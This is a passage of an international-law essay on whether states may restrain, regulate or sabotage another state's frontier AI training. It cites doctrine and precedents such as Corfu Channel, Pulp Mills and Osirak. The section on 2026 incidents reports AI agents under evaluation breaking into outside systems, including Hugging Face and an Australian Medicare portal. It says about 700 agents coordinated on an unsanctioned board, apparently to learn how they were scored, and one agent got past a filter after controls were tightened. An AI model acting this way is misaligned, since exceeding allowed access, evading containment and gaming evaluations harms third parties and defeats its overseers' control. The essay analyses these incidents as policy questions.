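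Finally, A would have to take measures in proportion to the danger. The Court asks for a national system, covering private companies, with legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism. B would not have to attribute the company's conduct to A, because A would be answering for its own failure to regulate. The Court also considers non-binding standards when deciding what diligence requires, so B could cite the Paris Call's commitments on outside evaluators and interruptible systems as evidence. A's voluntary agreement with its AI companies would be a weak defence, since it would have no enforcement mechanism.

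### Does the duty cover harm from AI?

A's best answer is that these duties belong to environmental law. Trail Smelter, Pulp Mills and the 1996 and 2025 opinions concern harm to air, water, land and the climate. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also cover harm to people and property, but only when an activity causes it through its "physical consequences". The Commission included this limit to exclude the foreign effects of a state's economic policies. If a model in A emptied bank accounts in B, the loss might fall outside the articles for a similar reason. If it shut down a power grid in B and hospital patients died, B could argue that the consequences were physical, even though the model acted through a computer network.

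Corfu Channel is a better starting point for B because it concerned ships and sailors, and the Court stated the obligation without reference to the environment. In the climate opinion, when summarising the argument for applying the duty to the climate, the Court said it had derived the environmental duty from a general no-harm principle stated in Corfu Channel. If the environmental rules are one application of a general principle, AI can be another. States also owe due diligence in other fields, such as protecting foreign embassies and preventing genocide.

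The disadvantage of Corfu Channel is that its obligation is narrower. B would have to show that A *knew* of the danger and that the acts A allowed were contrary to B's rights. Training a model on A's own territory does not obviously infringe any right of B's, and the infringement would come only later, if the model attacked something.

Hacking is the closest test of whether states accept such an extension. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts through information technology. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since treated due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice and *opinio juris* to support that. This disagreement is a problem for B, because the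 United States hosts several of the leading AI companies and doubts that the duty applies even to ordinary hackers.

Maroz holds that existing international law fully applies at every stage of an AI system's life but may not cover every specific risk. She considers a UN treaty premature and proposes voluntary principles in the meantime. Her position is compatible with a general duty on A to take care, but it does not support a specific limit on training.

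I think a court would more likely than not apply some form of the duty to prevent harm if a model caused deaths abroad, because it would be hard to justify requiring a state to control a company's fumes but not its software.

The harder case is a model that has not yet harmed anyone, where B would have to rely on the risk alone.

### Can the duty require A to stop?

Read literally, the Court's formula in Pulp Mills supports B, because it requires a state to use all available means to *avoid activities* that cause significant damage. The diligence required also rises with the danger. If a training run could kill millions of people abroad and no safeguard would reduce that risk to a tolerable level, it is hard to see how A could meet the duty without stopping the run.

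International law has precedents for temporary stops. In Pulp Mills the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay could not authorise or build the mills while the treaty's procedure for informing and negotiating with Argentina was still running. Under the 2001 articles, a state that has begun a hazardous activity without notifying its neighbours should, where appropriate, suspend it for a reasonable period during consultations if a neighbour asks. A state should also, if necessary, withdraw authorisation from a company that breaks its conditions. In 1973 the Court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australia while Australia's case was pending. France ignored the order, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the tests were lawful.

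A also has substantial arguments. The 2001 articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, so they presuppose that a state may host dangerous industries if it manages them carefully. If consultations with a neighbour fail, the state may go ahead, provided it takes the neighbour's interests into account. The Court likewise said in Pulp Mills that once the negotiation period had ended, Uruguay did not have to delay construction until the Court ruled. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused Ireland's request to halt the start of a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, and instead told the two governments to exchange information and cooperate on preventing pollution.

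Fossil fuels are the closest modern comparison, because the industry is profitable and widespread, and its worst effects lie in the future. IISD's *ICJ Advisory Opinion Fossil Fuel Feuds in The Hague* notes that neither the climate treaties nor the decisions of their parties spell out obligations for states that produce these fuels. According to an analysis on a Columbia Law School blog, no explicit prohibition on supporting fossil fuels is in sight, but the Court has raised the possibility that high emitters' continued support for them is illegal. Even though the climate science is strong, the general duty has so far produced a demand for regulation and a warning about licences and subsidies, but no judgment that a state must close its coal mines.

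The duty could therefore require A to stop a particular training run, if B proved that the risk was grave and that no lesser measure would control it. The stop would most likely be temporary, while A assesses the danger or consults. The duty does not support a permanent ceiling on capability for every developer, because the right measure depends on the project and the available safeguards, and both will change.

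### The argument from precaution and the right to life

B's main problem is proof, since experts disagree about whether advanced AI could escape control at all. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must act despite this disagreement. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many experts think there is some chance that AI could cause human extinction, and nobody can show that the chance is zero.
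2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle is a general principle of international law, and it now reaches beyond the environment.
4. Under human rights law, states must protect the right to life, and precaution tells them to do so before the danger is certain.
5. States are therefore already obliged to regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

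The first step rests largely on what experts believe. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such surveys show that the concern is serious and widespread, but they do not show how the catastrophe would happen or measure its probability. Critics of regulation say the concern has no basis beyond belief. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that a California safety bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction".

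The climate opinion gives B some support. The Court agreed with the law of the sea tribunal that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". If the duty to prevent harm applies to AI at all, A cannot ignore the danger merely because scientists disagree about it.

The third step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, and an EU court that extended precaution to health and consumer safety. But they also cite contrary authority in their footnotes. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body said that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel reported in 2006 that the principle's status in general international law was still under debate, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst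 concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. In the climate opinion, the Court said that, "where applicable", precaution guides states in deciding how much care the duty to prevent harm requires. Used that way, precaution affects how A must perform an existing obligation but does not create a new one.

Some of the evidence also shows that precaution permits action but not that it requires it. Under the food safety agreement, a government *may* adopt provisional measures when the science is insufficient. A could rely on this to defend its own AI regulations against a trade complaint, but B could not use it to make A regulate.

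In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that precaution placed the burden of proof on Uruguay. The Court answered that a precautionary approach might be relevant in interpreting the river treaty, but that it did not reverse the burden. B would therefore still have to produce evidence of the risk, and precaution does not displace the Lotus presumption on that point.

The human rights argument is stronger for people inside A. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that states must protect life against foreseeable threats, including those from private parties. It also said that a state must regulate companies on its territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. B could rely on this second statement, but the Committee's interpretations do not bind states. The United States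 holds that the Covenant protects only people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

Regional human rights courts disagree about whether a state owes duties to people abroad who are harmed by pollution from its territory. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that it may. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other states over their emissions, because it found that they were not within those states' jurisdiction. A model that threatened everybody would also threaten A's own population, so a resident of A might have an easier claim than B does.

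Even if every step succeeded, the argument would establish only a duty to regulate. Druzin and colleagues discuss the Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as an attempt to address existential risk. It would have required developers of very large models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, but it would have let companies continue training. The usual statement of the precautionary principle also asks only for "cost-effective measures". A would say that halting AI would do harm too, for example by leaving medicines undiscovered, so precaution can count against a ban as well as for one. That reply has less force where the possible harm is extinction, because later discoveries could not make up for it. Even then, A would have a wide choice of measures.

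### AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

The duty got its first realistic test on AI in 2026, when agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, got into other people's systems while companies were testing or training them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

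Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Agents under test or training entered outside systems including the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

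Hugging Face is based in New York, so the attack on it was largely a matter between two American companies. Another state would have a claim only if significant harm reached it, for instance through users or servers abroad. The Medicare portal is a clearer case because it belongs to a foreign government. Australia would have to show that the company's home state knew or should have known of the danger and did too little about it, because a company's agent is not automatically an organ of that state. It would also have to show significant harm or a risk of it. Altering patient records would probably qualify, but opening a page without permission probably would not.

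The dates support the United States on whether it knew of the July attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. American officials could hardly have known this before OpenAI did. In Corfu Channel, by contrast, Albania had been watching the water where the mines lay. An injured state could still reply that a diligent government would have required companies to monitor such tests and report breaches at once, since diligence includes looking for information.

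The defence of ignorance became much weaker once the companies had published their accounts. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in March 2026 that responsibility for AI cyber tools should depend on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable when a state deployed them. He argued that a state that skips testing, safeguards or supervision should answer for what the system predictably does. He was writing about tools that states themselves use, but foreseeability matters just as much when a state supervises companies. By September no government could plausibly claim that an agent's escape during testing was unforeseeable.

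The American response consisted of an investigation and the voluntary commitments in the White House accord, which nobody can enforce. On 30 September an official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026). An inquiry is a sign of diligence, but if the duty covers AI, the Court's requirement of legislation and an enforcement mechanism suggests that inquiries and voluntary commitments would not be enough for long.

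The companies mostly failed at containment. Anthropic had misconfigured its evaluations, and OpenAI's agents could reach one another and the outside world when they should not have been able to. A careful government would have required isolated networks, continuous monitoring and prompt warnings to anyone affected. A company could meet all these requirements and still train the same model, or a more capable one. The incidents are therefore good evidence for a duty to supervise the building of frontier AI, but much weaker evidence for a duty to prevent it.

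That could change if containment kept failing. The agent that prompted OpenAI's September pause only queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, so the harm was trivial. But it got past a filter after OpenAI had tightened its controls, which suggests better controls may not keep up with more capable agents. The pause also showed that stopping is feasible, so a government would find it harder to claim that ordering a stop is beyond the means at its disposal.

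## If building frontier AI breaches no rule, what may another state do about it?

Suppose that State A supervises its AI companies well enough to satisfy any duty to prevent harm, and that State B can find no other rule against the training run but still fears the model. B may respond in any way that does not breach its own obligations to A. If its response does breach one, B needs an excuse that international law recognises.

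The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) list six excuses for breaching an international obligation. One is consent, which A will not give. Force majeure covers events that make it materially impossible for a state to meet an obligation. Distress covers officials who break a rule to save their own lives or those of people in their care, such as a military pilot who lands abroad without permission in a storm. Neither helps a government that has decided to stop a foreign AI project. That leaves countermeasures, self-defence and necessity.

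### Countermeasures

A countermeasure would give B the widest choice, because B could suspend obligations unrelated to AI, such as those under a fisheries agreement. But A must first have committed a wrongful act against B. The International Court of Justice listed this condition first in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

The Lotus presumption therefore affects which state ends up as the wrongdoer. A can defend the training by pointing out that no rule forbids it, but B has no defence for suspending a treaty in response, even if it sincerely believed the training was unlawful. The International Law Commission warns in its commentary on the Articles that a state relying on its own assessment acts at its own risk, and may itself be responsible if the assessment is wrong. The tribunal in a 1978 arbitration over air routes said that each state "establishes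 for itself its legal situation", but the Commission reads this narrowly because the tribunal went on to find that France had in fact broken the agreement.

The risk is high with AI because much of the law is unsettled. Suppose B suspended a treaty because it believed the duty to prevent harm covers training runs, and a tribunal decided years later that the duty covers only environmental harm. A could claim compensation for the whole period of the suspension. Even the modest version of the presumption, under which an accuser must be able to name the rule breached, leads to this result.

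If A has breached a duty, B still has to meet several conditions:

- B must first call on A to comply, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The countermeasures must be temporary, reversible as far as possible, and directed only at A.
- They must be proportionate to the injury B has suffered, taking into account the gravity of the breach.
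- They may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights, peremptory norms or the inviolability of diplomats.

In the Danube case, the Court rejected Slovakia's countermeasure as disproportionate. Hungary had broken a treaty by abandoning its share of the works, but Slovakia had responded by diverting most of the river. B would also have difficulty showing that a countermeasure was proportionate, because the injury from a training run that has hurt nobody is hard to measure.

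The purpose of a countermeasure also limits what B may do. If A's breach was failing to supervise a company, B may press A to supervise it, but must stop once A does so and has made good any damage, even if the training continues.

### Pressure that breaks no obligation

Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response, needs no prior breach. The Commission's examples are restricting diplomatic relations, imposing embargoes of various kinds and ending voluntary aid. B could expel A's diplomats, stop joint research, refuse visas to A's engineers or ban the sale of AI chips to A.

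Whether a measure is retorsion depends on what B has promised. Nicaragua complained to the International Court of Justice that the United States had withdrawn aid, sharply cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar and imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention under customary law, but it held that the embargo violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

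Export controls on chips raise the same question, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict export bans between members, with an exception for essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review a government's use of that exception. In December 2022 China brought a complaint about American controls on advanced chips. If A and B both belong to the WTO, B should be ready to explain why the model threatens its security and not merely its companies' profits.

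The effect of retorsion depends on B's position in the market. Unlike a country that sells A mainly fruit, the Netherlands could slow A's training considerably, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A may also retaliate in kind. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, calls retorsion lawful but often inadequate.

B can always ask to negotiate. The UN Charter requires states to settle disputes peacefully, and the African Union (2024), in its common position on international law in cyberspace, presumes that an offer to negotiate is not coercion. B could propose advance notice of large training runs, visits by its experts or a joint limit on computation. A has no duty to agree, but it has some reason to talk if B controls something A wants.

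Any UN member may also bring a dispute or a dangerous situation before the Security Council. The Council may impose sanctions or authorise force without finding a breach, so the presumption does not protect A there, although a veto might. If A is a small state that has let a company build a dangerous data centre on its territory, and no permanent member objects, the Council could be B's best forum.

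### The half of Lotus that protects A

The presumption of freedom in the Lotus judgment covers only what a state does in its own territory. B therefore cannot justify shutting down a data centre in A by arguing that no rule forbids it. B needs a rule that permits it to interfere with training inside A, even though A needs no permission to train the model.

The Corfu Channel case shows how firmly the Court applies this. After the explosions of 1946, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, to secure evidence, it said. The Court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. It said that powerful states would keep the right of intervention Britain claimed for themselves. If Britain could not enter Albanian waters after an actual disaster that Albania should have warned it about, B can hardly enter A to prevent a possible one.

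The African Union quotes this passage from Corfu Channel in its common position. It adds that a state may not exercise enforcement authority on foreign territory even in response to *unlawful* cyber activity from that territory, and even if the enforcement causes no harm.

### Necessity

Of the remaining excuses, only necessity does not depend on anything A has done. It excuses a breach that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. B would use it to excuse an act such as a breach of a trade agreement or an intrusion short of force.

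States have sometimes succeeded with the excuse of necessity. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled oil that threatened the coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested. The International Law Commission cites the episode in support of the excuse. It also recalls that Germany pleaded necessity for occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which is why the conditions are so strict.

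B would first have to establish the peril. The Commission says that a peril must be objectively established and not "merely apprehended as possible", and that the state invoking necessity cannot be the sole judge. Some uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the danger. In the Danube case the Court added that a distant danger may count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary, which feared for its drinking water, failed this test. Experts are divided over the danger of advanced AI, so B would probably fail too, unless A's own tests had shown that the model was escaping.

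The act must also be the *only* way to protect the interest. If a lawful alternative exists, B must use it, even if it costs more or is less convenient. B would have to show that negotiation, export controls and the Security Council could not deal with the danger in time.

Next, B's act must not seriously impair an essential interest of A. A would argue that its AI industry is an essential interest. But if the danger were human extinction, B would be protecting A's population too, and under the Articles the interests of the international community as a whole also count. B's case on this condition therefore becomes stronger as the danger grows.

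A state cannot plead necessity if it has substantially contributed to the situation. This last condition could be a problem for the states most likely to plead necessity. If B had been racing A to build the same kind of model, A would argue that B had helped to create the danger it was complaining about.

Even if B's plea succeeded, it would excuse the breach only while the necessity lasted, and A might still claim compensation for its losses. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of aggression. The Commission says the excuse is not meant to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate, so B could not use it to justify bombing a data centre.

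### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists expect states to go much further than the law allows. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals will meet any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and claims that the great powers are already in it.

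As a forecast, the claim does not depend on the law, since states sometimes act unlawfully. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that such a dynamic will delay AI development by at least six months. He notes that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, but physical strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

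A government that adopted sabotage as a policy would have to defend its legality. It could break the law without carrying out a strike, because the UN Charter prohibits the threat of force as well as its use. If B announced that it would bomb A's data centres once a training run passed a certain size, the announcement would be unlawful under the test in the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons if the bombing itself would be unlawful.

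Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is the one behaving coercively, that this could be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage its project is self-defence. They reason that a state with sole control of such a system could develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that those rivals could not trust a promise to use the system peacefully.

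The legal right of self-defence is narrow. Article 51 of the Charter recognises it "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments also accept it against an imminent attack. In the Nicaragua case the Court held that even arming rebels in another country is not an armed attack on that country. Training a model on one's own territory is even further from an armed attack.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American professors of national security law, reach the same conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which asks whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They think this development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, so they rule out self-defence. They also think it is usually not prohibited intervention, which would have allowed countermeasures. Their conclusion on self-defence carries some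 weight because both are sympathetic to American freedom of action.

B's best reply is that it cannot wait, because if A's system could disable its defences within hours, B might have no chance to defend itself once the attack began. But governments usually describe imminence in the words that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster used about the British raid of 1837, a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that lasts for months leaves time for deliberation. If fear of a rival's future strength were enough, almost any large armament programme would justify war.

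Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt. Norms may do so, but until then the argument is a proposal to change the law. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend agreed red lines and verification, which would help B more than a wider right of self-defence would. If A accepted the red lines in a treaty, crossing one would be a wrongful act and B could take countermeasures.

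The position changes if A uses a model to attack. If A's armed forces directed a system to shut down power stations in B and people died, B could probably use necessary and proportionate force in response, and would have to report it to the Security Council at once. If the system had escaped A's control and done the same thing, that might not count as an armed attack by anybody. Several governments claim a right to use force against terrorists whom the host state is unable or unwilling to stop, and B might extend that claim to an AI system, though no state has yet tried this.

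### Osirak

The closest precedent for a preventive strike on a technology project is Israel's bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before Iraq had loaded it with fuel. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons.

Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for a resolution on the attack. *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned it as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called on Israel not to repeat it and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The Council imposed no sanctions, but the unanimous vote is strong evidence that governments at the time rejected a right to destroy a facility because of what its owner might later build with it.

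Paragraph 4 of the resolution is even more useful to A, because it recognises the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to establish programmes of "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. The word "technological" is broad enough to cover AI, and A would point out that a commercial model is at least as civilian as a reactor. But the Council was responding to an attack on a nuclear site and had no reason to consider technology in general.

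The resolution also rests on facts that have no counterpart in AI. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and had accepted International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of all its nuclear activities. The Agency had testified that these safeguards had worked satisfactorily, so the Council could rely on a neutral body's view that Iraq was keeping its promises. The Council also described the attack as a threat to the whole inspection system. A has made no such promise about AI, and no inspectors can vouch for its laboratories. B could argue that a state should not enjoy the protection Iraq received without accepting the obligations Iraq accepted.

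That argument is a good reason for A to accept inspections, but it doesn't make a strike lawful. The Council based its condemnation on the prohibition of force in Article 2(4) of the Charter, which protects every state, whether or not it has joined a non-proliferation treaty.

Iraq would have had to build a bomb and decide to use it, whereas a model might cause harm during training without anyone deciding to use it. This makes B's fear more urgent, but it also makes it harder to say that A is preparing an attack.

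Israel and the United States have also struck Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025. The Security Council's silence is poor evidence that other governments think the strikes lawful, because the United States can veto any condemnation.

### Does a low-level intrusion break any rule?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that B's interference would breach an obligation to A. Bombing clearly would, and a cyber operation that wrecks equipment on a large scale probably would. The point is disputed for an intrusion that causes no visible damage, because states disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that such an intrusion can break.

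The African Union holds that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. The Union, which represents 55 states, argues that a threshold would favour countries with the greatest technical capabilities. Kurosaki attributes the same view to France. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that spying by secretly accessing a foreign server violates sovereignty even if it does no harm.

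Britain is at the other extreme. According to Kurosaki, successive attorneys general have said since 2018 that sovereignty has not yet become a separate rule of international law in cyberspace. Britain relies instead on the prohibition of intervention, which an operation breaches only if it is coercive and concerns matters that a state may decide for itself. Most Western governments accept a rule of sovereignty, but think an operation breaches it only by causing physical damage or loss of function, or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. The United States says only that cyber operations may violate international law in certain circumstances.

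If Britain is right, B can invoke the presumption too, and Corn and Jensen argue this way. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, so they test it against the prohibitions of force and of intervention. They think most such operations would fall short of force. Whether an operation is coercive depends on its aim, so an attempt to dictate China's policy might be unlawful intervention. They conclude that international law would not bar some carefully limited operations against China's AI development, though they say they are not advocating them.

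Their argument depends on such operations breaking no other rule. Their published summary does not separately consider a sovereignty rule like the one the African Union describes. If such a rule exists, B commits a wrongful act as soon as it enters A's network, and A may take countermeasures against B.

A could also cite the territorial part of the Lotus judgment, which covers the exercise of power *in any form*. B would answer that the judges of 1927 meant policemen and warships, and that B's officials never left B. This answer is weaker for sabotage than for spying, because sabotage has its intended effect on machines inside A, and the Court treated effects as part of an act.

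State practice is harder to interpret. Many governments spy on one another's networks, but they usually deny it when caught, so the spying may not show that they consider it lawful. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court explained that a state confirms a rule when it breaks it while denying or excusing its conduct. If B secretly sabotaged A's training run and denied it, B would not be helping to establish a right to do so.

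Kurosaki thinks custom is moving towards the African Union's view. Many states hold that view, but it may be too early to call it settled custom. The United States and Britain, which conduct many of the operations the rule would restrict, have not accepted it, and most other Western governments still require some harmful effect. If a court found the law on low-level intrusions unclear and applied the presumption without its territorial limit, B would get the benefit of the doubt about its intrusion, just as A does about training.

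A government with a large AI industry should therefore be careful about how broadly it states the Lotus presumption. If state A says that everything not specifically forbidden is lawful, state B can cite that statement to defend an intrusion against A. A does better to rely on both halves of the Lotus judgment, which leave A free to act within its own territory and bar B from exercising its power there.

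The British position has the same drawback for Britain. Kurosaki points out that stealing a model leaves the original working normally. Under the middle view the theft might not violate sovereignty, and under the British view calling it unlawful would be harder still, because the thief has not forced the government to change any policy. A state that holds the British view could respond to the theft only with retorsion or, in an extreme case, a plea of necessity. Britain and the United States now describe AI infrastructure as a strategic asset and want to protect it from foreign access, but neither has adopted the legal position that would make such access unlawful in itself.
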